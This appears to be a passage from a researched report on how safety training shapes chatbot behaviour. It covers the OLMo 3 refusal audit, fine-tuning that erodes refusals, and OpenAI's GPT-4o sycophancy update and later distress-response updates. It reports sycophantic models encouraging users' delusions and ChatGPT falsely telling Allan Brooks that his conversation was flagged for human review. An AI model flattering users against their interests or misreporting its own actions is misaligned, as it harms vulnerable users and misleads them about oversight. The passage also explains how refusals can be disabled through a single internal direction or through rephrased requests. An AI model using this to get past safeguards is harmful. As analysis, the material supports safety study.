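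The audit also cannot show why Think gave more harmful answers than Instruct. Ai2 started Instruct from Think's supervised checkpoint, so Instruct had two rounds of safety examples, and the second round was larger. Qwen 3 allows a cleaner test of reasoning because it can answer with or without it. When Latif and colleagues turned reasoning on, harmful final answers rose by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points in all four model sizes, though the increase in the largest model was small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning before answering may therefore explain part of the gap between OLMo 3 Think and Instruct.

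Using a single answer per request matters less than it might seem. When Latif and colleagues varied the randomness of the supervised Instruct model's answers, its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at ordinary settings and rose to 8.3% only when the choice of words was unusually random.

### Changes inside the model

So few examples may have had such a large effect partly because refusal is a fairly simple behaviour for a model to learn. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests in a range of open chat models. It found one consistent difference, a "direction" in the space of possible values, that largely controlled whether the model refused. Suppressing this direction mostly stopped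 the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The models otherwise worked much as before, which suggests that safety tuning leaves a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects in place and links recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. A few thousand examples may be enough to create this link. Anyone who can change the model's parameters, such as a user of an open-weight model, can disable its refusals by breaking that one link.

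Qi and colleagues (2025), whose work Latif and colleagues cite, found that safety tuning acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with an apology and a refusal will therefore most likely continue as a refusal, even if the model has had no safety tuning, so changing the opening is an efficient way to change the whole answer. But if something gets the model past the opening without a refusal, the training has much less influence on the rest.

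Neither experiment used OLMo 3, so we can only infer that its tuning worked the same way. If it did, the findings would explain why the model refused most plain requests but did worse when those requests were placed inside a jailbreak.

### Erosion by later tuning

Safety tuning that changes so little may also be easy to undo by accident. Hawkins and colleagues found that tuning on harmless data could reverse a developer's reduction in toxic text. Later experiments tested whether such tuning also weakens refusals.

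Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned two small open models on two collections of about 14,600 ordinary instructions and answers, using existing versions without safety-related questions. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On SORRY-Bench, harmful answers increased substantially for both models with both collections. With the same data and settings, one model could give harmful answers to 73% or 82% of requests, depending on the seed and on chance in generating the answers.

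They also looked for the cause by having one of the models write its own answers to the same harmless questions and then tuning it on those answers. Safety declined much less, and after one pass through one of the collections it improved slightly. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from new content or a new style of answer, which pulls the model away from its earlier behavior, rather than from further training itself.

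Some of the same researchers later found a less consistent effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four chat models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. They followed each model until it did the new task well, as a business would before using it. Harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes through the data and then declined. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before. Two larger ones were about the same, and one that had started with a high rate of harmful answers was safer.

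Some apparent failures in this study were classification errors. Models tuned on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous help. Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

Together, the studies suggest that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, sometimes severely. The effect varies so much that nobody can predict it for a particular model and task, so a company that adapts a chat model needs to test it again afterwards. The problem applies more to adapted models than to chatbots run by large developers, which control every stage of training.

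### Judges, wording and languages

The main result of the OLMo 3 audit depends on the judge. Harmful answers fell by 56% for Instruct and 38% for Think according to SORRY-Bench's own judge, but by 90% and 81% according to the Claude judge. SORRY-Bench's judge is better validated, because its makers checked it against human labels and found good agreement. Latif and colleagues did not check the Claude judge's labels against human ones.

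The two judges measure somewhat different things. SORRY-Bench's judge scores compliance with the request, and the benchmark includes categories such as medical, legal and financial advice, where a careful answer may do no harm. This judge also rated a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters as less compliant than GPT-5.5 and both Claude models, while the Claude judge rated all three commercial models better than Qwen. The audit provides no firm figure for how often OLMo 3 gives harmful answers. On both judges' measures, supervised tuning brought a large improvement and DPO then reversed some of it.

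Even the setback from DPO depends on the prompts. Ettinger and colleagues reported that Instruct's average on their own safety tests rose slightly after DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9. On HarmBench, which consists mostly of direct harmful requests, its share of safe answers rose from 87.7% to 94.3%.

The wording of a request matters even more. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles and tested them on other models, but not on OLMo 3. The small Qwen model complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. Compliance rose from 23.2% to 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17.0% to 26.1% for GPT-5.5. These are the worst results among the 20 styles, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they show that a model with low rates on plainly worded requests, which is how OLMo 3 was tested, can still have serious weaknesses.

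These measurements also come from requests in English. The safety examples in OLMo 3's tuning data are in English, and general multilingual data made up less than 5% of the supervised tuning. Refusals learned in one language may carry over only partly to others. When Latif and colleagues translated the requests into five languages, compliance rose from 33.6% to 41.3% in a small Llama model and from 13.1% to 18.3% in the small Qwen model.

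GPT-5.5 and both Claude models complied less often after translation. This is weak evidence of safety because the researchers used a small model to translate the answers back into English before judging them, and a garbled translation counts as a failure to help. Average compliance across five languages can also be low even if the safeguards work badly in one of them. The audit therefore doesn't show whether OLMo 3's safety tuning benefits speakers of languages other than English.

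### Safety in the original training data

The alternative to tuning a finished base model is to make the base model safer from the start. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to help score how harmful web text was. Another model then rewrote moderately harmful passages to add explanations and context, and turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, or into lessons about why the behaviour is wrong. The researchers also inserted a marker into harmful text so that the model would learn to recognise such text.

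Before any tuning, the ordinary base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts, while the model trained on the altered data completed 11%, a reduction of 75%. Tuning achieved a 90% reduction in OLMo 3 Instruct on SORRY-Bench, but the models, prompts and judges all differed, so comparing the two percentages does not show which method works better.

Maini and colleagues next gave both models the same conventional tuning, with about 10% refusal examples, which allows a fairer comparison. Both then complied with almost no harmful requests, so this tuning was enough to erase the difference between them on this measure.

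The difference returned when the researchers tuned both models further on school mathematics. The ordinary model's rate of harmful answers almost quadrupled to 38.8%, while the rate for the model trained on safer original data rose only slightly, to about 8%. Safer original data thus seems most useful for protecting against the accidental loss of safety that later tuning can cause.

The safety improvement came from adding material to the training data, not from removing harmful text. A model trained only on the safest passages did worse than the ordinary one after the mathematics tuning, at 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to respond to harmful material. Adding the rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, the refusals to 25.1% and the moral lessons to 20.0%, and the special marker accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Three of these four additions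 teach by example, as supervised tuning does, but while the model is still learning language. They also require training a model from the beginning, whereas Ai2 could add its safety examples to an existing base model.

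## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: routine training that made a chatbot worse

The tests on OLMo 3 measure how often a model helps with a harmful request. A chatbot can also harm a person who makes no such request, for instance by encouraging a bad decision or confirming a false belief. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot more likely to do this. The company trained and tested the update in its usual way, released it to a service with about 500 million weekly users, and began withdrawing it within days.

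Nearly everything known about OpenAI's internal decisions on the update comes from two accounts the company published. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision to release. Willison (2025), a software developer, found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

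### The new reward signal

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after its launch in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined the promising ones. The training followed the usual order.

The reinforcement learning reward combined several signals. Some measured whether an answer was correct, helpful or safe, and others measured whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affected what the model learned.

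The April update combined changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

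Neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the role of the thumbs-up signal is plausible but unproven. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the problem worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

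### How preference training can reward flattery

Sycophancy in a chatbot means agreeing with or flattering users against their own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a way to make an answer look better without improving it, by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate answers.

Preference training can encourage this because people usually judge an answer when they read it, before they know how the advice turns out. Someone who asks about a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and discover the flaw a year later. Thumbs-up data probably makes the problem worse. OpenAI's contractors used written criteria to compare answers for InstructGPT, but users clicking a button have no such criteria and may be rating praise of their own ideas.

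A small preference among raters can become a large one in the trained model. Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell a product that has no customers yet, and the model can give a candid or a flattering answer. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer, InstructGPT's reward model formula scores it higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20.

Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, subject to the same kind of penalty for drift, with weight $\beta$, as in InstructGPT. If training runs until no further improvement is possible, the probability of each answer becomes

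$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability before reinforcement learning and $r$ is the score. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $(0.55/0.45)^{1/\beta}$. If the model flattered 20% of such users at the start, the results are:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
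| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |
| 0.02 | more than 99.9% |

The raters were almost evenly divided, but with a weak penalty the model flatters nearly everyone. The percentages are only illustrative, because real training stops before this limit and involves far more than two possible answers. But OpenAI did use a $\beta$ of 0.02 for InstructGPT.

Other reward signals can counteract this tendency. Suppose a second signal scores the candid answer higher by 0.10, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.04 and, with $\beta$ at 0.02, flattery falls from 20% of answers to about 3%. If user feedback has half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and flattery rises to about 75%. OpenAI has not disclosed its weights, but the example shows how a new signal could reverse a model's behaviour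 even with the old safeguard still in place.

### The tests before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users seeking dangerous help, but also covered some high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

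The company also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

Experienced staff also tried the model by hand. Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good test results and released it because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

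The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for users. Hands-on testing was more independent of the training signal, and it produced the only warning that OpenAI reports.

This failure only partly fits Yudkowsky's criticism of routine. OpenAI followed a standard procedure that gave false reassurance. But nobody attacked the system, and the company had already thought of the problem. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A fairly ordinary test for a known problem might have caught the failure,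 provided somebody could stop the release over a bad result.

OpenAI also admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work, even though requests for it had become much more common within a year. A test set of harmful requests would miss most of the risk in these conversations, because a model could refuse every such request and still tell a user in crisis to trust an impulsive plan.

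### The withdrawal

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

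Routine monitoring after release therefore worked better than testing before it. The quick withdrawal limited how long people used the update, but with that many users, even a few days could affect a great many conversations. Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update or estimates how many people it hurt. The evidence that the model became worse is mainly users' complaints and OpenAI's judgement.

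OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also planned an early testing phase that users could opt into and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Later in 2025 it changed how ChatGPT responded to people in distress.

### Allan Brooks's conversations

ChatGPT continued to encourage false beliefs after the earlier version was restored. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe during about 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Brooks had no history of mental illness. He emerged from the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini,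 and said the experience had left him shaken.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to contact the US National Security Agency about supposed security flaws.

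When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so and later described the case as "marked for human review". This was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged a conversation.

Brooks then reported severe psychological harm to OpenAI's support staff. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. After he objected, support sent general advice about chatbot errors and suggested using the thumbs-down button. He sent more details but still saw no sign that anyone had understood his report.

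Adler also ran the transcript through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released publicly. The technology news site Futurism reported that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. These results suggest that OpenAI already had a way to detect the pattern, though they do not show how unusual the conversation was, since a chatbot may agree with most users most of the time.

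It is less clear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations, and Futurism noted that the company had not said. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which might suggest that OpenAI was collecting the warnings and ignoring them, but the flags he published came from his own later analysis. Either way, no safeguard interrupted the exchange in time to prevent the delusion.

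OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and encouraged breaks during long sessions. The company has also acknowledged that safety features can become less reliable in long conversations. This matters because most tests of harmful answers, including the OLMo 3 audit, use a single request and a single answer. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes delusional spirals as exchanges in which a chatbot affirms an unusual idea and then keeps reassuring the person as the idea grows. Each message in such an exchange may look fairly harmless to a judge who reads it alone.

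By October 2025, researchers had counted at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. Nolan also describes a man with schizoaffective disorder whom police shot dead on 25 April 2025, the day OpenAI finished releasing the update. ChatGPT had at first appeared to encourage his delusions and anger, then urged him to seek help. His beliefs had reportedly developed earlier that month, so the timing does not show that the update contributed. Such reports also cannot show whether these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

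### The lawsuits and GPT-4o's retirement

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Brooks sued in November. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) put these and ten other suits under common management in February. The original request covered eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

The plaintiffs in those eight cases allege that GPT-4o was defective and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing or warnings. They blame its sycophancy, its memory of intimate details and its human-like manner for making users psychologically dependent. All eight cases concern harm in or after April 2025, but the complaint is about GPT-4o's design, and the withdrawn update was in use for only a few days. If the plaintiffs are right, the earlier version that OpenAI restored was also unsafe. OpenAI had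 compared the update with that version, and restoring it would not have fixed a problem that both had.

The February order settled only that the cases were similar enough for one judge to manage. In August 2026 another judge approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The courts do not appear to have ruled yet on whether GPT-4o caused any of the deaths or injuries.

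*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes later suits by eight state attorneys general, filed separately on 14 October 2026 after a similar one by Florida in June. The states allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety, especially to parents, and used sycophancy to keep people engaged. Their complaints go well beyond GPT-4o, covering issues such as children's data and the behaviour of autonomous agents. Four people or families filed private suits in San Francisco on the same day. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, said one of these concerned the death of a 15-year-old.

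OpenAI had by then stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, after many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

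## The ChatGPT update of October 2025: answers to people in distress

When OpenAI released its flawed GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had no required test for sycophancy or emotional reliance. On 3 October it updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, estimates the improvement. These estimates are probably the most direct public evidence of what a round of safety training did in real use, because they cover ordinary users' conversations as well as tests.

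### How OpenAI changed the answers

OpenAI describes a five-step process. It maps the ways a conversation could cause harm, then measures them with tests, user research and data from real conversations. Outside clinicians and safety specialists review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trains the model further and changes the product. Finally, it measures again and repeats the work where needed.

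Much of this depends on written guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each one describes a type of sensitive conversation and sets out good and bad answers. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that displaces a person's relationships or obligations. OpenAI uses the guides both to train the model and to score it, so a problem missing from a guide may be neither corrected in training nor reflected in the scores.

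More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the update. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts. Others rated answers from different models or advised on the general approach.

In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The new model acknowledges the fear but tells the user that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts". It then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. In another example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people offer.

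OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. This filled some of the gap in its testing that the GPT-4o update had exposed.

### Three sets of results

OpenAI measured the change in three ways for each of three subjects:

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance | Compared with |
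|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant answers in production, estimated | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Undesired answers to hard cases, judged by clinicians | 39% fewer (n=677) | 52% fewer (n=630) | 42% fewer (n=507) | GPT-4o |
| Compliance on hard tests, judged by AI | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% | GPT-5 of 15 August |

The production estimates are closest to what users experienced. They count answers that "do not fully comply" with the guides, which could include both minor lapses and dangerous replies, and OpenAI did not separate the two. It also did not publish the starting rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of relevant answers to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The first would prevent ten times as many such answers.

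The clinicians compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. The reductions may have been smaller because the clinicians noticed faults the guides didn't cover. GPT-4o may also have handled some of these cases better than the August version of GPT-5, which would leave less room for improvement.

The automated tests used more than 1,000 conversations for each subject. The new model failed 89% less often on psychosis or mania, 61% less often on self-harm and 94% less often on emotional reliance. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model would therefore tend to score better even if it were no safer overall, because some of its failures would occur on prompts not in the tests.

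*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. The researchers selected passages from real conversations in which a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly with users who became delusional. The rate of behaviour that encouraged delusions was 86.2% in the original replies, but 50.3% when the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same conversations. They expected a drop because they had selected the worst passages, though not all the original replies came from GPT-4o. OpenAI ran its August model afresh on the new tests, which removes the part of this effect due to chance, but that model's consistent weaknesses could still lower its score.

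The self-harm tests OpenAI already had when it released the August model show smaller gains. The share of acceptable answers rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on a test of self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% on one about instructions for self-harm. Failures fell by a little under half on each test. The update also seems to have slightly reduced accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

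### Finding rare conversations

To estimate a rate in production, OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of that number would be 750,000 people.

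The share of messages is even smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.03% for emotional attachment. At such low rates, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If $p$ is the share of relevant messages, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of relevant messages it flags) and $c$ its specificity (the share of irrelevant messages it correctly leaves alone), then the probability that a flagged message is relevant is

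$$P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{sp}{sp+(1-c)(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, and $p$, the share of messages that are relevant, is 0.01%. Among a million messages, 100 are relevant and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 messages. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags, about 1%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one irrelevant message in 10,000.

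OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. It warns that small differences in method could change its estimates considerably. The announcement does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its detector.

False alarms would probably make the update look less effective than it was. Suppose the old model answered 20 of those 99 relevant messages badly and the new one 5, a reduction of 75%. If the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of answers to the 9,999 irrelevant messages as bad, that adds about 50 to both counts. The total then falls from 70 to 55, an apparent reduction of only 21%. OpenAI could avoid much of this error by having people check the flagged conversations or using a stricter second detector.

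Missed conversations could bias the result in the other direction. When a user hints at suicide indirectly, the detector may miss the hint and so may the chatbot, especially if OpenAI's guides shaped both. The production estimate would then leave out some of the conversations in which the model did worst.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, show how a company can check for both missed cases and false alarms. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing how an automatic judge had rated them, and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Only six of its 11 flags (54.5%) were therefore correct, even though 1% of the conversations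 contained such signs. If only 0.01% of conversations contained them, a judge with the same accuracy would be correct in only about 1% of its flags.

Random samples also have to be large when the events are rare. Six cases are too few to measure sensitivity well. The judge caught all six, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 54% to 100%. If 0.01% of messages were relevant, clinicians would have to read about 60,000 to find six.

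One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of suicidal urges. When the user later wrote only in this code, a separate classifier that Ash uses as a safeguard did not flag the messages. A detector trained on more explicit language would probably miss such a conversation in ChatGPT too.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* gives an estimate of 0.013% from patients' medical records and describes it as converging with OpenAI's figures. The similarity does little to confirm either estimate, because the medical figure concerns patients diagnosed with psychosis whose records mention a harmful interaction with a chatbot, while OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of messages from all users.

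### The contribution of training

Along with the new training, OpenAI made crisis hotlines easier to reach, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and began routing some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI says its production estimate for self-harm covers the period in which it introduced both the new model and "additional safeguards", so some of the 65% reduction may come from changes outside the model.

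The automated tests are better evidence of what training contributed, though Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's difficult tests were poor at predicting modest changes in production. Here the changes were large and all three measures improved for all three topics, so it would be surprising if training had contributed nothing.

GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5 had already been through safety training, so these results measure the benefit of one more round, whereas the OLMo 3 audit measured the full effect of tuning.

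A greater weakness is that OpenAI graded its own work. It wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them and used AI graders to check the answers. Outsiders cannot repeat the production estimates without OpenAI's logs. The clinicians provide a partly independent check, but they belonged to a network that had helped write ideal answers and shape the training. The model might have scored well with them because it had learned the network's preferred style.

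The clinicians also often disagreed. Two of them gave the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician rated half the answers as undesired at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 71% to 77% is roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each rated only a fifth as undesired, chance agreement would be 68%, and the observed figures would be much closer to chance.

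Random disagreement tends to hide real differences between models, so the improvement could be larger than it appears in the clinicians' ratings. The disagreement also means that many of these messages have no single correct answer. One clinician may find a direct question about suicide necessary while another finds it abrupt, and a model can follow OpenAI's guides fully and still give an answer that a qualified person objects to.

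### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Long conversations like Allan Brooks's were a known weakness of ChatGPT's safeguards. In the October announcement, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described another update, in which the company trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of risk, including signs from separate conversations. An ordinary question may be dangerous if the user has earlier expressed a wish to hurt themselves or someone else.

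A specially trained model writes short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT overly cautious with a user who is not in danger, although users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

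OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively. The company again gave no starting rates. If the 50% gain means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most two-thirds before, since the new share cannot exceed 100%, and the previous safeguards had failed in at least a third of the cases. These cases were deliberately difficult simulations, and they evidently tested something different from the long conversations on which OpenAI had reported 95% reliability.

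Moore and colleagues provide an independent check with real conversations. They had 589 passages from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. At each point where the user had written a message, the researchers gave the conversation so far to a newer model and asked another AI model to judge its reply. They tested the models through the API, the interface that software developers use. The results for three OpenAI models were:

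| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages delusions | 32.3% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | About 21% | 35.5% | About 21% |

GPT-5.4 also helped with harm in less than 1% of the relevant replies, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's claim that its newer models respond better to delusional users. But GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on both measures in the table, so some of the later progress only reversed a decline.

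Responses were still worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages before the passage raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The judge agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time. The newer models were also continuing conversations that an older chatbot had already steered in a harmful direction, which a newer model might have prevented. But the method does show what can happen when someone returns to an old conversation after an update.

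### Prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reached less favourable conclusions about ChatGPT. In an August 2025 test, its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds interested in self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. More than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses were harmful by CCDH's standards (reported in *Education Week* by Vilcarino, 2025).

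CCDH then compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 120 prompts about similar subjects. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reported that GPT-5 was more likely than GPT-4o to give harmful answers and to keep a risky conversation going. If the August version of GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in these ways, that might help explain why OpenAI's clinicians found a smaller improvement over GPT-4o than the company found over the August version.

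According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), CCDH blamed safe completion, in which the model leaves out the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest cautiously instead of refusing entirely. Outsiders can reasonably disagree about whether the rest is harmless. General information about dieting may help most people who ask for it but encourage someone with an eating disorder, and a short test prompt often leaves the user's situation unclear.

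Stamatis and colleagues later repeated CCDH's tests on GPT-5 and two models that OpenAI released after the October update. The shares of harmful answers were:

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

The newer models did worse than GPT-5 on every subject. On two other tests, which used plainly unsafe requests and repeated attempts to obtain suicide or self-harm methods, all three models responded appropriately almost every time. So OpenAI's models seem reliable when the danger is explicit, but much less reliable when a harmful answer looks like ordinary information.

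Ash scored better than OpenAI's models on CCDH's prompts, at 6.2% overall, but it was much less likely to give information. On a separate set of questions about suicide, it directly answered only about 5% of those that clinicians rated very low risk, while OpenAI's models answered all of them. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, has an interest in the comparison.

Stamatis and colleagues tested the OpenAI models through the API too, which lacks some of the protections in ChatGPT. The October update was to ChatGPT's default model, so the API version of GPT-5 may not have received it. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to obtain several kinds of harmful content over a series of messages. They succeeded in 62% of attempts through OpenAI's API and 38% in the ChatGPT app. The app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, so the difference may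 come from the model, the app's extra safeguards or both.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested deployed chatbots by having an AI model play the part of people in crisis. GPT-5.5 asked about suicidal intent in its first reply, but its rate of serious harmful behaviour was between 10% and 23%. Some of the tested chatbots' harmful replies were warm and sympathetic, but deepened a user's dependence or made suicidal thoughts seem normal. A test that checks only whether the chatbot recognised the danger would miss these replies.

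### ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents on technology, has tested ChatGPT several times with teen accounts. In October 2025, it rated ChatGPT "High Risk", though it said the safeguards had improved (Common Sense Media, 2025). The following month, in tests with a Stanford laboratory, it found that ChatGPT and three rivals had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often missed other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025).

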